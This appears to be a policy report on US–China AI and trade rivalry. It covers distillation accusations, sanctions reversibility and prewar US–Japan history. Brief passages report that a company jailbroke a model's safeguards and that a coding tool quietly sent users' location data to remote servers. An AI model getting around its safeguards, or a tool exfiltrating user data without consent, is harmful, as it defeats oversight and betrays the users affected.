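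The White House joined the accusations on 23 April, three weeks before Trump went to Beijing. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models. The memo named no companies, but a State Department cable to American diplomats named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a similar campaign involving nearly 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks. In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of taking capabilities from Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's newest models.

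On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI made the most detailed version of these claims in a joint advisory. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the agencies' allegations against each of six companies.

| Company | What it allegedly improved | American models it allegedly used |
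|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 and R1 | Versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 | GPT-4o for K2 and Claude Fable 5 for K3, among others |
| Alibaba | Qwen | Claude and GPT-5 |
| MiniMax | M2 | Claude and Gemini |
| StepFun | Step 4 | Claude and GPT-5 |
| Z.AI | Step-by-step reasoning | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 |

The agencies said the six companies had extracted billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process, since at least late 2024. They called distillation the core of the companies' strategy and said the Chinese government was "likely" aware of it. SecureWorld notes that the agencies offered no direct evidence of state direction. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies believe Beijing tacitly encourages the practice but does not direct it.

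### How strong is the evidence?

The advisory is unusually precise, which makes it more credible because the American companies could contradict false claims about their own models. But those companies also made the original accusations. Caixin Global describes OpenAI and Anthropic as champions of the investigation, and the agencies may have relied partly on their records. The February accusations, the April memo and the September advisory could therefore be based on much the same evidence, so they should not count as three independent findings.

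Release dates weaken part of the case against DeepSeek. The company released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. The oldest Claude model that the agencies name, Claude 3.7, came out in February 2025, and GPT-5 and Grok 4 followed that summer. These models came out too late to help train the original V3 or R1, though DeepSeek later released updated versions under the same names. The agencies also called DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading because it omits the cost of distilled data. That figure is for the original V3, and of the models the agencies list, only early versions of GPT-4 could have supplied such data for it. DeepSeek has said that it trained V3 on data from the web and did not intentionally include text generated by OpenAI's models. But by 2024 the web already contained a great deal of such text, so DeepSeek could have included some unintentionally.

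The claim about Moonshot involves a very short period. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, withdrew it on 12 June after a government order, and restored it around the end of the month. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, Fable 5 had been available for less than three weeks in total. That makes it implausible that Fable 5 was the main source of K3's abilities. China's commerce ministry has made a similar argument, complaining that its accusers ignore how soon Chinese models follow American ones. Fable 5 could still have made a smaller contribution, because developers can carry out the last stages of training in days.

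The amount of data also suggests that distillation on the alleged scale could have saved the Chinese companies time and money without explaining most of what they have achieved. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so 10 billion distilled tokens would be less than 0.1% of that. But a small number of excellent examples late in training can greatly improve how a model reasons or writes code, and the agencies say Moonshot used its distilled data in these late stages.

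### Beijing's reply

Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry called the April claims "utterly groundless". The commerce ministry replied at greater length after Kratsios accused Moonshot. CSET's translation of its statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States* (2026), notes that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while also arguing that companies in both countries do it. These positions are not strictly contradictory, but the ministry would not have needed the second argument if it expected everyone to believe the denial.

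On 9 September the ministry answered the joint advisory. In Sinocism's translation, *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), the ministry called distillation a neutral method that developers use worldwide, including in the United States. It accused Washington of double standards, saying that American companies also distil Chinese models, and of using its security agencies to protect a few companies' interests. It threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese AI companies, but also offered to discuss the problem in the new government dialogue on AI.

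*America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), an essay from Fudan University, gives examples of American developers building on other developers' models. Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley built their Alpaca and Vicuna models with text from OpenAI's GPT models. The American company behind the coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and acknowledged this only after outside developers noticed. Even Anthropic, in its February announcement, called distillation a widely used and legitimate method.

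American officials accept that distillation is legitimate, so the dispute is mainly about consent. The Cursor example is a weak parallel because Moonshot published Kimi K2.5 for others to build on, while Anthropic does not offer Claude in China and its terms restrict using Claude's outputs to build competing models. The commerce ministry argues more persuasively that broad geographic restrictions in user agreements are unfair and that Washington is using a security warning to support them. A Chinese specialist told Caixin Global that American companies chose lobbying over lawsuits because neither country's law clearly defines distillation.

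The Fudan essay also argues that distillation cannot transfer a new model design, and credits DeepSeek with several such designs. This is a good reply to the claim that Chinese models are simply copies, but a company can invent new designs and still train its models on another company's outputs.

American companies disagree about distillation in ways that match their interests. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models that others might copy. On 24 July, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and others published a letter asking policymakers not to confuse a common technique with unauthorised data collection. Nvidia sells chips to companies that use distillation, and in August Meta released a model trained partly by distillation. CyberScoop reports that the leading American developers themselves face lawsuits for training on copyrighted work without permission. These developers' complaint about distillation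 may still be justified, but they have a commercial reason to describe a breach of their terms as a threat to the nation.

The advisory is weaker evidence of hardening than its language suggests. It imposed no penalty, and the two governments still discussed AI at their trade talks 12 days later. Penalties would be a more serious step. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) reports that on 22 April a House committee approved a bill that would create a public list of companies responsible for such copying and authorise sanctions against them.

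One recommendation in the advisory could make technical cooperation harder even without sanctions. The agencies advised American companies to subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers without telling them, though the agencies said safety researchers should be told. But a Chinese laboratory testing an American model for dangerous behaviour would have to trust that the company had recognised it as a safety researcher, and two governments comparing test results could argue about whether they had tested the same thing.

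### China's warnings about Claude

In June 2026, China's Ministry of State Security warned about relay services, which connect Chinese developers to AI models, including foreign ones. According to The Star's *Leaks and backdoors*, the ministry said some operators store users' data without enough encryption, sell it, or secretly substitute a cheaper model for the one a customer has paid for. It advised developers to choose authorised platforms. The ministry acknowledged that some relay services are legitimate, and its complaints were mostly about the relay operators. Many governments would give similar advice about an unregulated market, so the warning is very weak evidence of hardening, even though it came from a security ministry.

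Li and Chen report for Reuters that on 8 July a vulnerability database run by China's industry ministry warned of a serious "backdoor" in Claude Code, the American company Anthropic's tool for writing software. According to the warning, versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 could send a user's location and identifying information to remote servers without consent, and users should remove those versions or upgrade to one without the code.

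Anthropic did not deny that the code existed. Quartz reports that the company called it an experiment meant to stop unauthorised reselling and protect its models from distillation. Anthropic also said that it does not permit the use of Claude Code in China.

Both accounts can be true, since a company can have a defensible reason for collecting information about its users without telling them. "Backdoor" is probably the wrong word, because it usually means a hidden way into a system and the database described information being sent out, but a programmer at a Chinese bank would have good reason to object to either.

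The database's advice to upgrade is the best evidence that officials treated this partly as a real flaw. If they had only wanted Chinese programmers to stop using American tools, they could have advised removing Claude Code altogether. The warning also listed the exact versions affected and a fix, as ordinary security notices do. Rivalry probably affected how prominent the warning became, because the code helped identify users linked to China, and Anthropic had recently accused Alibaba of copying its models.

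Alibaba went further than the ministry and told employees to stop using Claude Code at work from 10 July, citing the backdoor risk. This was a company rule, not an official designation. Alibaba had a security reason for the ban, but it also makes the competing Qwen models and was in a public dispute with Anthropic, so the ban would have made sense even if relations between the two governments had been excellent.

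### The order that switched off two American models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, and a less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5, mainly to vetted organisations. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to obtain a licence before letting any foreign national use either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. A source told Fortune (2026) that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

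American export controls on AI had mostly covered chips. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the order an unprecedented use of export control law because it applied to people merely using a model. The Commerce Department partly reversed the order after about two and a half weeks of negotiations, according to S&P Global.

The best public evidence of the order's motives is Lutnick's letter. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), based on a copy of the letter, reports that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. Both accounts can be true if Lutnick named a danger without explaining why he thought it was imminent.

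An administration official told Axios that the department issued the order after another company claimed to have "jailbroken" Mythos, meaning it had got around the model's safeguards. Fortune identifies that company as Amazon. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and had revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find.

The claim of an actual Chinese intrusion is much less certain. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits ‘partly’ due to suspicions over Chinese access* (2026) traces it to one unnamed person, who told Semafor that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos 5. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not mentioned Chinese access in its conversations with the company. Officials may have kept such a suspicion to themselves, but no public evidence confirms that they had one.

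Anthropic's later commitments fit the jailbreak explanation better than the Chinese intrusion one. GovCon Wire reports that Anthropic began working with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others on a shared way to rate how serious a jailbreak is, and invited outside researchers to report new ones. If a Chinese intrusion had been the main problem, stricter identity checks would have been a more natural remedy, though the government may have asked for them privately.

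The order also changed little for China, because Anthropic already barred users there, while customers in Britain and Canada lost access they had been entitled to. The evidence for treating the order as a sign of US–China rivalry is mainly one sentence from an anonymous source and a general fear that officials expressed about several countries.

### How similar are the two sides?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic officially serves users in mainland China. Beijing has not approved Anthropic's services either, so according to Quartz, the company has no legal route into the country. Many Chinese engineers still use Claude Code, often at their employers' expense. Anthropic and the Chinese security ministry both want those engineers to stop using unauthorised intermediaries.

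China relies less on designations because its general rules already keep foreign models out. According to Remler, developers must register public AI products with the internet regulator and pass a security assessment before launch. Their models must also reflect "socialist core values" and refuse to produce content that undermines the state. These rules also apply to Chinese developers and began as domestic political control. They still restrict an American company more than a public warning would, because it cannot lawfully offer a chatbot to the Chinese public without approval.

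The United States has no equivalent approval system, and private users there can freely download most leading Chinese models. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. gov't orders Anthropic to disable its newest AI models worldwide* reports, citing a US congressional commission, that Chinese laboratories' share of downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, rose from about 1.2% in late 2024 to about 30% a year later. China's commerce ministry says nearly 200 American start-ups have urged Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese models.

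Counting designations would therefore make the United States look more hostile than it is. Washington has to issue a new measure each time it restricts a Chinese model, and each one makes news, while Beijing can keep an American model out without any new action. It is better to compare what users in each country may lawfully do, and by that standard China is much more closed. But China's restrictions are older and more general, so they are weaker evidence that the rivalry has recently hardened. A new American rule against private use of Chinese models would be a larger change than another Chinese warning about Claude.

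### The American company that the Pentagon blacklisted

In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk, which could severely limit its federal contracts (Martin, 2026, *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*). That category exists mainly for suppliers that an adversary might use for spying or sabotage.

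Anthropic has sued the administration over the designation, according to Tom's Hardware. The dispute is about who decides how the American military uses AI, and involves neither a Chinese company nor an accusation of Chinese influence.

While the Pentagon was calling Anthropic a threat to national security, other parts of the government, including the Pentagon's own NSA, treated the company's technology as valuable. Tom's Hardware reports that the NSA is understood to use Mythos in offensive cyber operations. The NSA also led the September advisory, which warned that China was stealing from Anthropic and other American developers by copying Claude and other models.

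## What makes a measure hard to undo

The Commerce Department partly reversed its June 2026 order against Anthropic's newest models after about two and a half weeks. The Jackson–Vanik amendment, which Congress passed in 1974 to press the Soviet Union to let its citizens emigrate, applied to Russia until 2012, 18 years after American officials began to consider Russians free to leave. Legal form explains much of this difference, because the department could change its own order, while lifting the amendment for Russia took a vote in both houses of Congress and a president's signature. Legal form is much less useful for predicting which effects will last after a measure ends.

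### American measures, from speeches to statutes

A president can reverse a speech by giving another one, with only political consequences. An executive order is nearly as easy to undo, because the president can revoke it by signing a new one. Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI on the day he returned to office in January 2025. However, rules that agencies have already issued under an order stay in force until those agencies withdraw them.

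Officials can also restrict a single company by letter, without publishing anything. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, a deputy assistant secretary signs such letters, and the same office can withdraw them. The November 2026 chip rule also lets BIS impose a licence requirement on a supplier of foreign data centres by informing it, according to National Law Review. Letters are quick to undo, but they are often private, so a foreign government may never learn that officials have withdrawn one.

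Most American agencies that want to change a published rule must first propose the change, invite comments and wait. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) from these steps. Trump and Xi agreed to their truce on 30 October 2025, and 11 days later BIS suspended its rule on the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (BIS, 2025) removed the rule's text from the regulations but scheduled its return a year later, so BIS had to act again to keep the rule from coming back. It published an extension on 9 November 2026, one day before the deadline, and the pause now runs to 10 January 2027.

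Declining to enforce a rule is the fastest way to undo it, but also the easiest to reverse. BIS declined to enforce the Biden administration's diffusion rule for 18 months before formally repealing it, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). During that time the rule was still on the books, and exporters were protected only by BIS's announcement that it would not enforce it.

It is harder to remove a company from the Entity List, the main US export blacklist, than to add one. A committee from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one. Similarly, *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, a regulation reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires a unanimous vote to grant a foreign buyer trusted status but only a majority vote to take it away.

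Suppose, for illustration, that five departments vote independently and each has an 80% chance of favouring a company's removal from the list. A majority would favour removal about 94% of the time, but all five would agree only about 33% of the time. Real departments influence one another, and one that loses a vote can appeal through two higher boards to the president, who does not need unanimity. The unanimity rule therefore protects listings mainly from officials, since a president determined to remove a company could do so.

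A restriction in an annual spending law expires unless Congress repeats it, while a permanent statute lasts until Congress passes another law to end or change it. In practice, both kinds can outlast the conditions that produced them, even though the annual restriction ought to be much easier to end.

### Jackson–Vanik

*The Jackson-Vanik Amendment* (Pregelj, 2005) explains that the amendment was a direct reaction to severe limits the Soviet Union placed on emigration in late 1972. Congress extended it to all "nonmarket" economies. A country that restricted emigration could not receive normal American tariff treatment or certain credits, although the president could waive the penalty for a year at a time.

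Russia gained normal trade relations through a 1992 agreement. The House Ways and Means Committee's *The Russia and Moldova Jackson-Vanik Repeal Act of 2012 Section-by-Section Summary* (2012) records that Russia had fully complied with the emigration requirements since 1994. The Jackson-Vanik amendment probably outlasted that compliance for so long because it had so little effect. The Moscow Times (2012) called its effect more symbolic than practical, since presidents kept renewing Russia's trade status. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, countries with renewable status had the same trade advantages as those with permanent status and were very unlikely to lose them. American exporters therefore had little reason to lobby for repeal, and a member of Congress who proposed it risked looking soft on Moscow.

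This changed when the World Trade Organization (WTO) invited Russia to join in December 2011. WTO members must give one another permanent normal trade relations, so keeping the amendment would have put the United States in breach of the rules. The House voted 365–43 for repeal in November 2012 and the Senate 92–4 in December, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Permanent Normal Trade Relations (PNTR) Status for Russia and U.S.-Russian Economic Ties*. Such large margins suggest that the amendment had lasted mostly through neglect, because few members voted to keep it once doing so had consequences.

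The votes are imperfect evidence of this, because the same act imposed new sanctions on Russian officials. The sanctions were named after Sergei Magnitsky, a tax adviser who had died in a Moscow jail in 2009, and some members may have cared more about them than about the repeal. The repeal did little for trade. The Jewish Virtual Library records predictions that American exports to Russia would double to $22 billion by 2017, but Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and the West imposed new sanctions.

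### The Wolf amendment

Since 2011 the Wolf amendment has barred NASA and the researchers it funds from working bilaterally with Chinese organisations. Exceptions need specific authorisation and a certification to Congress and the FBI, according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek NASA, FBI investigation into China-linked research* (2026). The restriction is part of annual spending legislation, so Congress could end it in any year by leaving it out.

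Leaving a restriction on China out of NASA's funding bill is hard because members of Congress vote on NASA's money as part of a much larger package. In January 2026, Congress combined three spending bills and rejected deep cuts to science that the White House had proposed. The package passed by 397–28 in the House and 82–15 in the Senate (Kiraly and Koeppel, 2026, *NASA is funded. Now what?*). A member who objected only to the restriction on China would have been foolish to vote against the whole package. The realistic chance to remove such a clause comes earlier, when a few committee members draft the bill, but they have little to gain from appearing to help China's space programme.

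Jackson–Vanik lasted partly because it was permanent law, so Congress never had to vote to renew it. The Wolf amendment has to be renewed every year, but it survives partly because Congress renews it within large spending bills that cover much else.

American politicians have recently tried to strengthen and widen the restriction. In February 2026 two senior Republicans, Charles Grassley and John Moolenaar, asked NASA and the FBI about a 2024 paper that had only Stanford and Chinese authors and acknowledged NASA funding. They also asked how many waivers researchers had sought since 2015, which suggests no public count exists. In March a Senate committee approved a bill on NASA's programmes that would bar the agency from cooperating with China in any way, according to Jalopnik's *Senate Lays Out Its Biggest Plans For NASA In Years* (2026). Since this is not a spending bill, the ban would probably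 not need annual renewal.

Global Times' *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026), citing The Washington Post, reported in August that a rule proposed by the White House budget office would effectively extend the Wolf restriction to all federally funded research. The public sent nearly half a million comments, and about 88% of the 50,000 that the Post analysed were negative. The rule was due in October, but a stopgap spending law delayed it until December. If it takes effect, a future president could withdraw it without Congress, but American university AI laboratories would by then have begun to organise their work around it.

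### How far law constrains Chinese leaders

China's commerce ministry can suspend its own notices almost at once. Its first suspension of the minerals ban took effect the day it was announced, according to The Business Times' *China suspends ban on exports of gallium, germanium, antimony to US* (2025). The ministry also adds foreign companies to its export-control lists by announcement, and it can suspend or remove those listings the same way. It does not appear to need anything like the unanimous vote needed to undo American listings.

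Chinese regulations and national laws have more formal protection. Only the State Council, China's cabinet, can repeal the regulations on foreign disruption of supply chains that it issued in April 2026. Amending a national law, such as the Export Control Law of 2020, requires a vote of the National People's Congress or its standing committee. These requirements bind commerce ministry officials, but they hardly constrain Xi, because the Communist Party controls both the cabinet and the legislature. Many of the laws also allow officials to act without requiring them to, so Beijing can ease its policy without changing any text.

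The more serious constraints on Chinese leaders are political and economic. Beijing's guidance that state-funded data centres should use only Chinese AI chips is not a law, and leaders could withdraw it in days. But Chinese chipmakers have expanded expecting those sales, and local governments and state funds have invested in the factories. Leaders would also have to explain why they were again relying on a supplier they had called unreliable. Outsiders know little about how much such objections matter to Chinese leaders, so any estimate of how quickly they could withdraw the guidance is less certain than the legal position suggests.

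### What remains after repeal

The American rule on subsidiaries was in force for only six weeks, from 29 September to 9 November 2025. BIS expected its suspension to reduce licence applications by only 245 over the following year. But the rule has had a wider influence on exporters. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) advises companies to update their contracts and their checks on customers' ownership now, because BIS can restore the rule without further notice. Law firms earn money from such work, but the advice is sensible for an exporter that might face the rule in January. A company that has paid for a system to trace who owns its Chinese customers will probably keep using it, and may avoid customers whose ownership is unclear, even if BIS repeals the rule.

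When Beijing suspended its ban on mineral exports, Tom's Hardware doubted that the pause would fully restore buyers' confidence in Chinese supply, and noted that Western governments were still paying to develop other sources (*China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S*, 2025). A new refinery outside China needs customers for many years, so governments that have subsidised one are likely to protect it with tariffs or purchasing rules, which would be a new barrier to trade with China.

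Expertise takes longer to rebuild than supply. An American space scientist who began work in 2011 has had very little chance in 15 years to run a joint project with a Chinese institute. If Congress dropped the Wolf amendment, that scientist could legally start one, but would not know whom to call or which Chinese laboratories did good work. The same could happen in AI safety if the proposed research rule were adopted and stayed in force for a decade.

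Allied rules can also outlive the American policy that encouraged them. Japan and the Netherlands have their own controls on chipmaking equipment, which Washington cannot repeal. *Easier In Than Out* (Attia and Grauvogel 2019) found that more than 50 of the 109 sanctioned countries in its data faced several senders at once. All the senders lifted their sanctions in the same year in less than a third of these cases. The paper also describes the European Union's 1989 arms embargo on China, which had practically no effect on European arms sales by 2019 but remained formally in place, partly because it has no expiry date or review clause.

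### Research on how long sanctions last

Sanctions are the closest comparison to chip export controls for which researchers have data on hundreds of cases, though most sanctions are broader. Attia and Grauvogel collected data on more than 290 sanctions imposed by the United States, the United Nations, the EU and regional organisations. American sanctions lasted longest, averaging eight years, compared with seven for the UN, six for the EU and five for regional organisations. Some sanctions were still in force when the data ended, so the final averages will be higher.

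About 85% of the sanctions in this collection had ended by 2018, but fewer than half ended with the target meeting some of the sender's demands. Governments therefore often have to choose between keeping a measure that has failed and lifting it without a concession. The way the US designs sanctions makes this choice harder. Only 5% of US sanctions decisions had an expiry date and about 10% required a review, while more than a third had no clear objective. Unlike most US sanctions decisions, the truce suspensions force officials to make a decision every few months.

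A larger dataset supports the same conclusion. *International Sanctions Termination, 1990–2018* (Attia and Grauvogel, 2023) uses official documents on 399 cases, more than 73% of which had ended by 2018. Sanctions lasted significantly longer when the sender changed its goals or invested in monitoring, and ended sooner when it stated clearly what would end them. The American chip controls have the features associated with long duration. Their stated purpose has grown from limiting military systems to impairing China's ability to make advanced chips, and the United States has never said what China would have to do to have them lifted. The findings on duration are correlations, though, and governments may state clear terms mostly in disputes that are easier to settle.

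*From Imposition to Lifting* (Kwon, Nagengast and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to trade after sanctions end. Its sample includes 795 pairs of countries with complete trade sanctions that one side imposed and later lifted between 1950 and 2019. The paper uses each pair's usual trade and each country's overall trade that year to estimate how much the pair would have traded without sanctions. Its main estimate, −0.859 on a logarithmic scale, means that sanctions reduced trade to about 42% of that level (e^−0.859 ≈ 0.42), a fall of about 58%.

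After sanctions lasting up to six years, trade returned to its earlier level or rose above it, but after longer ones it tended to stay lower. In a shorter account, *How trade sanctions affect bilateral trade while they are in force*, Kwon, Nagengast and colleagues (2026) suggest that business relationships decay and companies permanently move their supply chains. They also found that trade tends to recover faster when both countries belong to the WTO, as the United States and China do.

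The six-year threshold is less well supported than the main result. The long sanctions in the sample fall into only 10 groups, with the sanctions in each group starting and ending in the same years. One group of 14-year sanctions accounts for more than half of the observations from periods when long sanctions were in force. Long sanctions also tend to arise from worse disputes, which would reduce trade afterwards even if the length of the sanctions had no effect.

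The first broad American chip controls will be six years old in October 2028. Nothing sudden will happen then, and other US–China trade could help preserve business relationships. But few governments under sanctions have spent as much as China on replacing what they can't buy, so sales of advanced chips may recover less than trade in the study did.

### Current measures compared

The table compares current measures by how easily governments could undo them. The times and the final column are estimates. For the AI dialogue and the H200 licences, undoing the measure means ending cooperation or trade.

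| Measure | Who can undo it | How quickly | What they would give up | What would remain | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue and planned incident channel | Either president | At once | Possible warnings in a crisis | Almost nothing | Yes |
| Licences for Nvidia's H200 | US Commerce Department | Days | Chip sales and a 25% fee | Chips already delivered | Yes |
| US subsidiaries rule (suspended) | Commerce Department | Days | A bargaining chip | New customer checks | Yes |
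| US remote-access chip rule | Commerce Department | Days | A limit on China's rented computing | Chinese orders for domestic chips | Partly |
| US controls on chipmaking equipment and memory | Commerce Department; allies for their own rules | Weeks; longer for allies | Much of the US lead in computing | Chinese factories and suppliers | No |
| Entity List entries | A committee of departments, or the president | About a month; longer on appeal | Leverage and support in Congress | Lost customers | Partly |
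| Pentagon list of Chinese military companies | The Pentagon or a court | Days; months in court | Support in Congress | Damaged reputations | Partly |
| Wolf amendment | Congress | The next annual spending law | Protection from looking soft on China | Lost contacts and expertise | No |
| China's minerals ban (suspended) | Chinese commerce ministry | A day | Leverage over US industry | Foreign refineries and stockpiles | Partly |
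| China's data-centre chip guidance | Chinese leadership | Days | Sales for Chinese chipmakers | Software written for Chinese chips | No |
| China's supply-chain regulations of April 2026 | State Council | Weeks | A legal basis for retaliation | Foreign companies' caution | Partly |

This report counts the controls on equipment and memory as irreversible, which is its least obvious classification. A lawyer might reasonably call them reversible, because BIS could lift them with the same kind of rule that opened H200 sales. But Chinese factories have spent several years finding or building substitutes, and selling China better equipment would help it make chips long after Washington reimposed the controls. An American government would therefore find it much harder to lift them as a short-term concession.

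China's data-centre guidance becomes harder to undo with every data centre that engineers design around Chinese chips, even though it needs no law and Beijing could drop it without telling anyone. If Beijing withdrew it within the next few months, most of its effects would still be avoidable, so the case for classing it as hard to undo will strengthen with time.

The minerals ban is more reversible than the angry language around it suggests. American buyers have few other sources of gallium, so if Beijing lifted the ban, they would have to return to Chinese suppliers for several years even if they no longer trusted them. Beijing will not be able to count on their return once refineries outside China are running.

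### Promises that a government can withdraw in a week

Easy reversal also has a drawback. If officials can lift a restriction in a week, they can restore it just as quickly, so lifting it may reassure nobody. Clingendael's *The Complex Road to Undoing Sanctions Regimes* (2025) lists this trade-off between reversibility and credibility among the main dilemmas of sanctions relief.

Recent events support the objection. Beijing saw the November chip rule as a breach of the two leaders' understandings, but nothing in American law prevented BIS from issuing it. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2025) predicted that the suspended subsidiaries rule might remain a negotiating tool. A concession that the other side can easily withdraw is worth very little to a company making long-term investments. A Chinese cloud company choosing chips for the next five years, for example, would be unwise to depend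 on an American licence that Washington could withdraw after a month of poor relations.

Jackson–Vanik is evidence that a temporary promise can still reassure people if it is renewed regularly. For about two decades Russia's normal trade status depended on yearly decisions in Washington, but each renewal made the next more predictable, and traders had little reason to fear losing it. The US–China truce has a much shorter record, and its latest extensions last only two months. Renewals this short can't build the same confidence, especially if a government introduces new restrictions between them.

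Permanent concessions would also have drawbacks. In the United States they would usually need an act of Congress, and there is more support in Congress for restricting China than for reassuring it. Either government would offer less if it could never withdraw a concession. A Chinese law promising exports would not be much more credible than a ministry notice, since the same leaders control both.

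Reciprocity is a more practical source of credibility. Crowell & Moring describes the pause on the subsidiaries rule as an exchange for China's pause on its rare-earth controls. If BIS restores the rule, American manufacturers may lose access to rare earths, and if Beijing restores its controls, subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies may lose access to American technology. Each government therefore has a reason to keep its pause in place, even though its own law lets it end the pause. The two governments could strengthen that reason by extending the pauses for a year or more and promising several months' notice before ending them. Either could still act at once in an emergency, but it would have to break a public commitment to do so. Companies would also have less reason to prepare for a new cut-off every few weeks.

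## Signs that came before lasting breakdowns

Great powers have used export licensing against each other, let agreements lapse and suspended exchanges before, and in some cases their cooperation then ended for many years. Historians and officials have documented three such breakdowns well in United States relations: with Japan in 1939–1941, with the Soviet Union in 1974–1980, and with Russia in 2014–2026. An outsider at the time could see only part of what historians now know, so an account of each breakdown has to separate public events from secret ones.

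### The United States and Japan, 1939–1941

Japan went to war with China in July 1937, and the first US economic measures in response had no legal force. On 1 July 1938 the State Department told American aircraft companies that it strongly opposed selling planes to countries whose forces bombed civilians. Exports of aircraft to Japan stopped, according to *Relations With Japan 1938-1940*, the department's 1943 account. Officials also discouraged Americans from lending to Japan.

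The first legal step toward a US embargo on Japan came on 26 July 1939, when Secretary of State Cordell Hull gave Japan six months' notice that the United States would end their 1911 commercial treaty. Hull wrote that the treaty contained provisions "which need new consideration" and did not mention an embargo. But the treaty guaranteed Japan the same treatment as other trading partners, so ending it removed the legal obstacle to an embargo. Press Association's *Abrogation Of Trade Treaty With Japan* quotes a New York Times correspondent who wrote that the notice "paves the way" for a Senate proposal to ban sales of arms, iron and steel to Japan. Trade barely changed at first, but newspaper readers could learn 28 months before the attack on Pearl Harbor that Washington was freeing itself to stop it.

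| Date | Event | Public at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| 26 July 1939 | US notice ending the commercial treaty | Yes |
| July–October 1940 | US export licensing; ban on scrap iron and steel | Yes |
| 12 September 1940 | US ambassador warns that an oil embargo would probably bring retaliation | No |
| 27 September 1940 | Japan's alliance with Germany and Italy | Yes |
| 2 July 1941 | Japan's leaders decide to advance south, even at the risk of war, and to keep negotiating | No |
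| 25–26 July 1941 | Japanese troops enter southern Indochina; US freezes Japanese assets | Yes |
| 6 September 1941 | Japan's leaders set an early October deadline for talks | No |
| 16–18 October 1941 | Japan's prime minister resigns; the war minister, Hideki Tojo, replaces him | Yes |
| 5 November 1941 | Japan's leaders set a new deadline of 25 November | No |
| 26 November 1941 | Japanese fleet sails for Hawaii | No |

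Washington restricted trade with Japan one product at a time. From August 1940 officials refused licences for aviation fuel and most machine tools, and in October they stopped exports of scrap metal. Japan's ambassador protested that the scrap ban might be an "unfriendly act". The U.S. State Department's *Economic measures by the United States affecting trade with Japan* lists 19 presidential orders and proclamations between December 1940 and May 1941. The United States was also rearming and needed many of these materials itself, so an observer in early 1941 could reasonably have taken a new licence rule for copper as domestic policy rather than pressure on Tokyo.

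Oil was much more dangerous. Japan imported about 90% of its oil, and at least three-quarters of those imports came from the United States. After the asset freeze of July 1941, Japan needed American permission to spend its own dollars. Roosevelt meant to let some oil through, but officials released no money to pay for it and shipments stopped. *1941년 미국의 대일 자산 동결 조치에서 실질적 대일 금수 조치까지* (안, 2024) describes the two standard explanations. Anderson blamed a "bureaucratic tangle". Utley blamed Dean Acheson, the assistant secretary of state who led the committee on foreign assets, for imposing an embargo on his own authority. Roosevelt found out weeks later and left the embargo in place.

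Leaders in Tokyo could see that the oil had stopped, but they could not see this confusion. JACAR, a Japanese historical archive, holds a speech of 12 September in which the war minister told students to economise because fuel was short. If either explanation is right, a measure the president had not intended did more to harden the rivalry than most of those he had signed.

Morton's *Japan's Decision for War* describes how Japan kept negotiating with the United States while preparing to fight. Negotiations began in February 1941, and in August Prime Minister Fumimaro Konoye offered to meet Roosevelt in person. Japanese planners intended to call off the attack if diplomats reached an agreement, even after commanders had received the final order, so the talks were not simply a trick. But the two sides could not agree on the withdrawal of Japanese troops from China. American codebreakers were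 reading Japan's diplomatic messages, so Secretary of State Hull knew that the proposal of 20 November was Tokyo's last. An outsider who judged relations by the number of meetings would have found 1941 more hopeful than 1940.

### Expectations of future trade

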